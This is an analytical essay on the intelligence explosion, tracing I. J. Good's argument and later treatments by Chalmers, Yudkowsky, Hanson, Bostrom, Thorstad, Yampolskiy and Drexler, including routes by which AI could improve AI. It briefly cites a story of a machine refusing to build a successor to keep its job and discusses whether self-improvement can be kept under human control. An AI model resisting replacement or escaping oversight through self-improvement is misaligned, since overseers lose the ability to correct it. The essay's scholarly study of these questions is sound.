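# The intelligence explosion and whether self-improvement can be held behind general capability

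## What did I. J. Good argue?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, so that machine capability rises very fast. The British mathematician and statistician Irving John Good named the idea in 1965, in a paragraph that is still its best-known statement. Good broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War with Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men discussed intelligent machines there. He adds that writers on runaway AI usually include Good's paragraph but often cut it short.

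### The passage of 1965

Most of the 1965 paper concerns brains, memory and meaning. The argument itself takes up three sentences near the beginning, where Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
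3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps depend largely on the definition. Because it covers all intellectual activities, Good does not have to show separately that a very clever machine would be a good engineer. The third step still has a small gap, since a machine could be a better designer than any human and yet be unable to improve on its own design. Later philosophers spelled out the usual answer, which is that humans designed the first such machine, so a better designer than any human should be able to improve on their design.

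The fourth step is much less secure. The passage supports it only with the word "unquestionably", and "explosion" could mean several things. Three years earlier, in a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a comparison with past rates of progress, and a much weaker claim than singular growth, which would pass every finite level before some fixed date. Some later authors mean singular growth when they use Good's word.

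Barrat finds that the docility proviso is the part most often left out of quotations. The proviso is odd because the owners are to learn from the machine itself how to control it, so they must be able to rely on its advice before they have that control. Good was still hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat quotes, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

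### The earlier versions

Good cited three earlier texts of his own for the idea. In the oldest, a book review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (Good, 1951), he guessed that a machine would go from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". That same year, Turing similarly expected that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser, 2012).

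The explosion first appears in a lecture that Good gave at IBM in December 1958 and that IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good (1959) argues only in the last paragraphs that once people have a machine that is "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100,000,000, they can use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He wrote that whether this ended in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

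In Good's 1959 lecture, a machine needs only to be good enough at designing machines to start the process, even if it is hopeless at poetry or politics. By 1965 Good treated design ability as part of an all-round superiority, and most later discussion has kept the two together.

The 1962 essay is more explicit about how the process would begin. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton or better with a further small percentage increase in cost. They would then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good therefore has the makers supply the machine's knowledge of itself, rather than assuming that it has this knowledge from the start.

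Good also considered why the explosion might not happen. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be no more than "fantastically useful" for tasks such as finding information and translating. A brain above a certain number of neurons might run into insurmountable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but gave no calculation for those odds. In a note at the end of the essay, the editor added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

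### How Good expected people to build it

Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working at the same time, perhaps connected by short-range radio. The machine would also have a large store of information and an ordinary computer for the more formal work. It would need to be very good at using ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

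Good proposed a learning rule for the machine. Each artificial synapse, or connection between two units, would have one of a fixed set of strengths. A synapse that contributed to a success would have a small probability of moving up one step, and one that went unused for some time would have a small probability of moving down one. People would educate the machine by reward and punishment, much as they educate a child. The machine would not need to rewrite the learning rule. It would learn under the rule its makers had set, and the explosion would begin once it was capable enough to design another machine.

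Barrat remarks that Good was more right about neural networks than he knew. Good's predicted dates were less accurate. In the lecture he predicted a really useful artificial brain in twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. These errors count against Good as a forecaster, but they don't weaken his argument, which concerns what would happen after such a machine existed.

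Two of his guesses about difficulty bear on the argument more directly. The first came from watching babies, whose early achievement of becoming familiar with objects and sounds seemed to Good more remarkable than anything later in their intellectual development. If that was right, "most of the struggle" would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. The second was a reply to the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Together, these guesses imply that nearly all the difficulty lies below the human level and very little just above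 it. Good had no measurements for either guess, and if progress beyond the human level turned out to be slow and expensive, the first machine to match a human engineer would be a much less dramatic event than he supposed.

### What the argument leaves open

In this passage, Good does not say how much better each machine is than its designer, or give a scale for measuring the difference. "Even better machines" could be twice as capable as their designers or barely better. This matters because a series of improvements can go on forever without adding up to much. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as the third step requires, but no machine is ever as much as 22 per cent better than the first.

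The passage also does not say how long each improvement would take. Its premises would hold whether a new design came every week or every thirty years. In earlier texts, Good seems to have expected rapid change. In 1962 he wrote of medicine making "giant strides every month". In the lecture he expected a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size". That is a reason to expect useful machines to appear suddenly, but it does not settle how long a useful machine would need to design its successor. Good also thought people could influence the pace. He valued work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers partly because it would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt.

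Good also leaves it unclear how far the machine is supposed to change itself. His main argument is about a machine that designs other machines. But in 1965 he mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and he answers that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The 1962 essay similarly suggests that the owners of a selfish machine could permit it to improve itself "by becoming larger". So Good allowed for both routes, with self-alteration as the fallback. Later retellings often reverse the emphasis. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer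 to the original. It treats his idea as a feedback process in the development of technology, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code.

### Learning and self-improvement

Good already had some of the vocabulary for separating these things in the lecture. In his terms, an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it modifies the procedure based on experience in a way that tends to improve it. Its method for modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, which Good called "type II". An organisation that improves this method is doing type II learning, and there can be further levels above that.

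*Ordinary learning* is the lowest level, in which a system gains knowledge or skill through a fixed learning procedure. Someone who gets faster at typing by repeating the same drill every morning is learning in this way. Machine learning has mostly worked this way too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) starts from Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, on which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. The paper notes that designers typically choose a system's inductive bias (the built-in assumptions that steer what it learns from its data) in advance and hold it fixed.

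*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), architecture or learning procedure. A laptop that deletes unused programs has modified itself and starts up faster, but it is no better at finding further ways to speed itself up. Self-modification can overlap with ordinary learning, since a neural network that keeps adjusting its own weights by a fixed rule is doing both.

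*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement that raises the capacity to make further improvements, whether the system changes itself or builds a successor. For example, a machinist can use a lathe to cut a more accurate screw, fit that screw to the lathe, and then cut an even better one. The loop is the same if the new screw goes into a second lathe. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for recursion by asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. The typist's extra speed fails this test, but a better drill might pass. Usage varies. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) reserves the term for a system that takes part in modifying itself, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to AI that speeds up AI research in general, and explains that "self" refers only to the structure of the process. The wider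 sense fits Good better, because his machines mostly build other machines.

*General capability* is competence across many kinds of task. A handyman who can mend a tap, rewire a lamp, hang a door and work out an unfamiliar boiler from its manual has it on a small scale. For an AI system, these tasks include AI research. *Self-improvement ability* is how much a system can contribute to making itself or its successors more capable. By these definitions, it need not rise at the same rate as the system's other abilities, just as the handyman may take on new kinds of repair for years without getting any better at making tools.

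An ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense could not keep learning in the same way while its ability to improve itself lagged behind, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. But a system can be very useful long before it meets that definition, and the 1959 version of the argument requires only a machine that is good enough at design. If developers could make self-improvement slower or much more expensive than ordinary learning, general capability might keep growing without setting off Good's explosion. This would be difficult because designing AI draws on programming, mathematics and the planning of experiments, which people want from a capable system anyway.

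## Does an explosion follow from Good's premises?

Good's passage is too short to test step by step, so later authors rebuilt his argument with the missing premises written out. The philosopher David Chalmers produced the most explicit version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

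1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. A successful ban on AI+ would therefore not refute the argument, since Chalmers claims only what happens without defeaters. He thinks unwillingness or active prevention is the most likely reason an explosion would not occur.

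### Getting past the human level

Good started from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so he did not have to explain how engineers would get there from one that only matches people. Chalmers fills this gap with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because their users can usually improve the algorithm or run it for longer. If the first human-level machine comes from a method that is not extendible, Chalmers expects the machine to help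 people find one that is.

Chalmers doubts that human intelligence lies at a limit, because he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. That is a fair reason to expect some room above the human level, but it doesn't show how much room there is or what it would take to use it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that the step to AI+ needs only a small extension, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods for the later steps.

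Those later steps are Good's own argument. Chalmers measures how far the first AI+ exceeds its creator, and counts a machine as the next in the series only if it exceeds its own creator by at least as much. This requirement excludes the shrinking gains that Good's wording permits. If every machine in the series can build the next, the series eventually reaches AI++. The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can build such machines. For that, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

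The thesis needs to hold only for one type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough. These figures assume a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Chalmers concedes that the argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and he restricts it to scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence.

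Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. It assumes a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, that helps a system create systems with still more G. It also assumes a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. If both assumptions hold and nothing intervenes, G and H both explode. Chalmers worries that the two might be only weakly linked, so that G grows alone and produces machines that program brilliantly and do little else. That would make his conclusion less interesting. But a weak link would help a developer who wants capable machines without an explosion, because that developer needs H to grow while G stays where it is.

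None of this settles how fast the series would run. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster computers and then run on them. If speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out such singular growth, but Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on it. He uses speed as a fallback, arguing that even if no machine could be much cleverer than a human genius, one that did five years of the Manhattan Project's work in a second would be close to AI++.

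### Is it enough to build an equal?

Three years before Chalmers, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall pointed to a gap at the start of the series. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) supposes that humans are intelligent enough to build a machine as intelligent as they are. That machine could then build another equal, but it does not follow that the humans or the machine could build anything better, let alone keep improving without limit. Hall calls the level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", and he asks whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

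Some evidence suggests that the ability to learn or self-improve need not lead to an explosion. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Humans learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, without runaway improvement. From the 1950s, researchers tried to build programs that improved themselves, but even the most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, stalled. A more theoretical objection is that a system needs strong built-in assumptions, or inductive bias, to learn quickly, but these assumptions restrict what it can learn.

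Hall replies by pointing to the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, gets set in his ways and dies, but science as a whole has survived repeated changes of basic theory, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine of human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so unlimited improvement is possible after all. But he thinks it would require many machines at the level of research scientists, for which he suggests an IQ of about 140, and time for them to develop theories and turn them into working software. Hall therefore expects any takeoff to be slower than usually described.

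This answers the worry that learning will hit a ceiling better than the worry that it will slow down, since a community can go on learning forever and still learn more slowly each century. Hall points to the exponential growth of science so far, but that growth happened while societies kept adding scientists. One of his reasons for calm was his prediction that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled trades in which AI systems became useful.

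### What does each round of improvement pay?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to replace the question of whether machines can improve machines with one about the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If a system uses mental work to make minds larger, faster or better designed, how much more mental work do those minds then do, compared with the work that went into improving them?

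Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1 the reaction levels off, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, but the example shows that the time each round takes matters as much as its yield.

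He then describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. With logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work pay back 3. If the system reinvests those 3 units, the total return is still only 3.001, so the process stops almost at once.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems reinvest their gains much as the world economy does, and growth speeds up gradually.
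- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** A system improves its own software or rents more computers, and becomes vastly more capable before it has to wait for anything slow, such as a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is the most likely outcome, and his main evidence is human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, each advance should have taken natural selection far longer than the last. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size supports this too. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, evolution could have used each improvement in the brain's wiring to shrink the brain and save energy. Instead, human brains became about four times the size of chimpanzees'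 brains, so a larger brain must still have brought enough benefit to justify the energy it used.

Yudkowsky then extends the argument from evolution to AI. Natural selection worked on brains from outside, with pressure he treats as roughly steady. If a mind improved itself, each gain would increase the pressure for the next. He concludes that such a mind would either get stuck because it was not clever enough to find the next improvement, or get past that point and accelerate, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

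Yudkowsky discusses a good objection to his own argument. People achieve far more than chimpanzees partly because there are many more of them and because language lets them pass on what they learn. Most of the advantage may have come from first gaining this ability, which a species can do only once. He answers that humans may have only barely gained it, since machines could copy whole skills from one mind to another. But he concedes that the first small amount of sharing may have been worth more than all the rest would be. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another problem in their comment on Chalmers's article. Creatures who ask how intelligence evolved must live somewhere that it did evolve, so their own history could make an extremely hard process look easy.

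Even after these objections, Yudkowsky has reasonable evidence against one pessimistic view, that every gain in intelligence needs an exponential increase in hardware. The evidence for an explosion is weaker. Fossils provide some evidence about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains up to the human level. But no early human designed a brain, so fossils provide no direct evidence about how much better a designer becomes with a better brain, and Yudkowsky has to make an assumption about that.

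### One machine or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky attributes the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and one AI system would be tiny compared with seven billion people. Growth would speed up as machines took over more of the work, until the economy was doubling every one to twelve months.

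Hanson made his own case in a late 2008 blog debate, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge once it can undercut most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

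The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs both a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

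Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay partly in "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In his 2013 paper, he wrote that farming, science and computers all produced gains that compounded, but none of them let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make the equivalent changes to itself. Hanson wrote that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build on past success any better than human teams with tools.

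Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI, since his tools left the minds of his team as they were. The point about small insights is stronger. If progress in AI comes from thousands of minor improvements, then no single system is likely to find most of them, and competitors can copy many of the ones it finds. Hanson notes that the transitions to farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked.

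But this is mostly a case against one machine or team leaving everyone else behind, and a much weaker case against rapid growth. An economy that doubled every month would easily count as explosive by Good's comparison with past rates of progress, whoever owned the machines. Hanson also objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Three centuries of that would add 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

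### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reduced the question to a ratio, which the philosopher David Thorstad examines in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In Thorstad's account, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

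For a small example, take a system with an intelligence of 1 and a recalcitrance of 10. Let the optimisation power each year equal the system's own intelligence, as if it did all the design work itself. In the first year it gains 1 divided by 10, and reaches 1.1. After that, everything depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

| Year | Recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence | Recalcitrance stays at 10 | Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (10 divided by intelligence) |
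|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 4.2 | about 16,000 |

The three systems are hard to tell apart for the first five years. The middle one grows exponentially, at 10 per cent a year, which nobody would call an explosion. The system in the last column would pass every finite level of intelligence at year ten if its gains came continuously rather than once a year. Bostrom assumes this kind of falling recalcitrance, and with his figures intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

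The model gives an explosion because Bostrom assumes progress gets easier as the system gets cleverer. He supports this with Moore's law, the long-running tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He supposes a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Doubling from 1 to 2 adds one unit, and doubling from 2 to 4 adds two, so the same effort would produce larger and larger gains.

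Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more labour and money. Thorstad takes this as evidence that recalcitrance was rising. The effort per doubling did rise, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors about three million times, while the effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell enormously.

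Thorstad's other reply, that transistors are not units of intelligence, is stronger. By his figures, the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Unless we can convert transistor counts into intelligence, Moore's law cannot show that intelligence gets easier to increase.

### Does improvement keep getting harder?

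Thorstad also has broader objections, which apply to Chalmers and Yudkowsky as much as to Bostrom. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim is so unlikely at the outset that it needs exceptionally strong evidence. Fast growth often flattens out. In a well-known 1960 model, the human population becomes infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

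His main reason for expecting AI to slow down in the same way is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because the easy ideas would still be gone.

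Bottlenecks are another reason an explosion may not follow. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms make chips harder to improve.

Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Whether gains are linear, however, depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess ratings, a given gap in points means the same odds of winning at every level of play. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds of beating its original version by the same factor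 every year. Its progress is linear in points but exponential in odds, and no one has shown which measure better indicates a machine's ability to design other machines.

The earlier papers contain replies to several of these points. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system to avoid slow investments such as chip factories while it can get quicker returns from better software. He adds that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around obstacles. Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. On the burden of proof, Yudkowsky argues that the alternatives look simpler mainly because fewer people have defended them at length, and that anyone who tried would run into just as many difficulties.

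None of this removes the fishing problem. More capable researchers could still outpace it for a while, and economists have built growth models to work out when. Thorstad allows that declining research productivity may not much hinder progress that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore strong against growth through many orders of magnitude, which AI++ seems to require, and weaker against a shorter burst. A tenfold improvement within a few years would fall well short of AI++ but could still be faster than any change people have had to manage.

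### How does design ability respond to added intelligence?

Most of these disagreements come back to the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called it the key issue in 2012, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. An economist would state it as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Here the input is the designer's intelligence, and the output is the intelligence of the best machine it can design. Chalmers needs an elasticity of at least 1. If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator and the elasticity stays constant, the series goes as follows:

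| Elasticity | Intelligence the series can approach, compared with the first creator | Generations needed to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 times | never |
| 0.98 | 117 times | 168 |
| 1 | no limit | 49 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 19 |

The thesis can be slightly false without much effect on Chalmers's conclusion, since with an elasticity of 0.98 the series still passes a hundred times its starting point. With an elasticity of 0.9, however, it never reaches three times. An argument that design ability rises "roughly" in proportion to intelligence is therefore too imprecise to establish whether an explosion would happen. The table also shows growth by generation rather than by year, so even an elasticity above 1 would produce a slow process if each new machine took a decade to build.

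Chalmers offers little evidence about the size of this number. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation's gain larger than 10 per cent. As an example, he says that Alan Turing's design capacity exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but this was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance.

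Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that it equates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer. He adds that it is unclear whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

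They also show that the thesis joins two separate relationships. One is between intelligence and skill at design, where Turing's contemporaries suggest a loose connection. The other is between skill at design and the quality of the next machine, which depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Either could pull the elasticity below 1. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains anyway. He adds that a defender of Good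 can say that designing AI is different, because a machine's designer is not limited to the brain a pupil already has.

Thorstad and Chalmers disagree more about the long run than about the next few machines. Thorstad accepts that proportionality may have held at some points in the history of computing, but denies that it would last through a long process of self-improvement. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case that it would last long enough. Neither estimates the elasticity for machines that design machines, or how quickly it would fall.

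## Must the machine modify itself?

In Chalmers's series, as in Good's main argument, each machine builds the next one and never has to alter itself. Its owners could switch it off as soon as the next one was built. This matters to anyone who hopes to hold self-improvement back, because a rule about what a system may do to itself does not cover its work on other systems.

### Five ways for AI to improve AI

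Most current AI agents consist of a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, and a harness, or scaffold, which is the program around the model. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, the harness includes the tools the model can call, the information it receives with each call, its memory and stored skills, and the code that coordinates them. An AI system can work on either part, and also on the training process, the next model or the chips.

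| Route | What changes | What stays fixed | Rough time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the harness | Tools, instructions, memory, coordinating code | The model's weights, and usually the tests that judge each version | Hours |
| Changing its own weights | The model's weights | The architecture, and usually the rule for updating weights | Minutes to days |
| Altering the training process | Training code, data or update rule | The current model, until someone trains with the new process | Hours for a small trial, months at full scale |
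| Training a successor | A whole new model | The old model and the chips | Months |
| Designing chips | The hardware that later models run on | The current model and the chips already in use | Years |

These times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend heavily on the size of the system. The faster routes also tend to allow less total improvement. A better harness gets more out of a model, but it can't supply abilities the model lacks, so a developer who rewrites only the harness will eventually have to wait for a new model.

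The routes also feed into one another. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 to improve algorithms, including those for training the models it runs on. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve works on an outside product and leaves its own search procedure fixed. But if that product is a faster way to train its next model, AlphaEvolve benefits without rewriting itself.

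### Seed AI

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky developed the self-modifying version of the idea under the name "seed AI", a system designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. He thought the programmers would first have to build a system with a fair amount of general intelligence, and that for some time they would still do nearly all the work of improving it. The AI would begin with small components that had clear measures of success. Each component it improved would then be partly its own work, and any later gain in its overall intelligence, whether the programmers or the AI produced it, might let the AI improve that component again.

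Human knowledge also builds on itself, but Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement because human brains stayed much the same. A seed AI would also improve its own ability to make improvements. He therefore concluded that the history of human culture is a poor guide to the speed of a seed AI's growth, which could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

This contrast is useful, but it does not require a system that modifies itself. If an AI designs a better AI that then takes over the designing, the designer has improved just as much as if the first AI had modified itself. Yudkowsky also suggested giving a seed AI something like a sense organ for code, which human programmers lack. That is a reason to expect such a machine to program well, but it would have the same advantage when working on another system's code as on its own.

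### Yampolskiy's three levels

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted programs by what their changes to themselves achieve. He called the lowest level self-modification, in which a program alters its code without getting better, like a computer virus that disguises itself from detection software. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which includes useful changes. At the middle level, self-improvement, a program tunes itself but keeps essentially the same algorithm, and its gains are large at first but eventually stop. At the top level, recursive self-improvement, a program can replace its whole algorithm several times, and each version is better than the last at producing the next.

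Yampolskiy illustrates the middle level with a program that makes other programs run faster. If it is run on its own code, it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second time and soon nothing, for a total speedup of about 24 per cent. Buying more memory would not lift a system to the top level either, though inventing a faster kind of memory could. In 2015, he knew of no working program at that level.

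His definition of the top level is too strict. He writes that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make larger and larger improvements, so the definition already includes an explosion. A system might get better at improving itself with every version, but by a smaller amount each time. Such a system would be recursive in the ordinary sense, yet it fits none of his levels.

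Yampolskiy also sees a problem with the word "self", because it is hard to say what stays the same when a program replaces most of its own code. He suggests that such a program is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. He also allows for indirect recursive improvement, in which people and AI programs improve AI together. These additions leave hardly any difference between modifying oneself and building a successor.

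### Drexler's loop without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that the feedback Good described does not require a self-modifying agent. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. As separate systems take over more of these tasks, the feedback gets tighter, even if no single system ever changes itself. Automated research might produce a general agent that transforms itself, but it would not need one.

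Drexler expects developers to work this way because learning and competence can be separated. We call a child intelligent because she learns well, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. People combine the two, but software developers routinely separate them. They can leave a released system fixed while a much larger development process collects data from every copy, trains an upgrade and tests it before anyone installs it. If the upgrade installs automatically, people may call the whole process self-modification, but Drexler thinks that label depends mostly on where they draw the boundary of the system.

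This is encouraging for anyone who wants general capability without a runaway loop. A translation system could have superhuman knowledge of the world and take no part in developing AI. But the development process behind such products would still contain the loop, and Drexler sees "no obvious limits" to its pace, although he also expects people to control it readily. On his account, they would be controlling a research organisation and its tools rather than a single machine.

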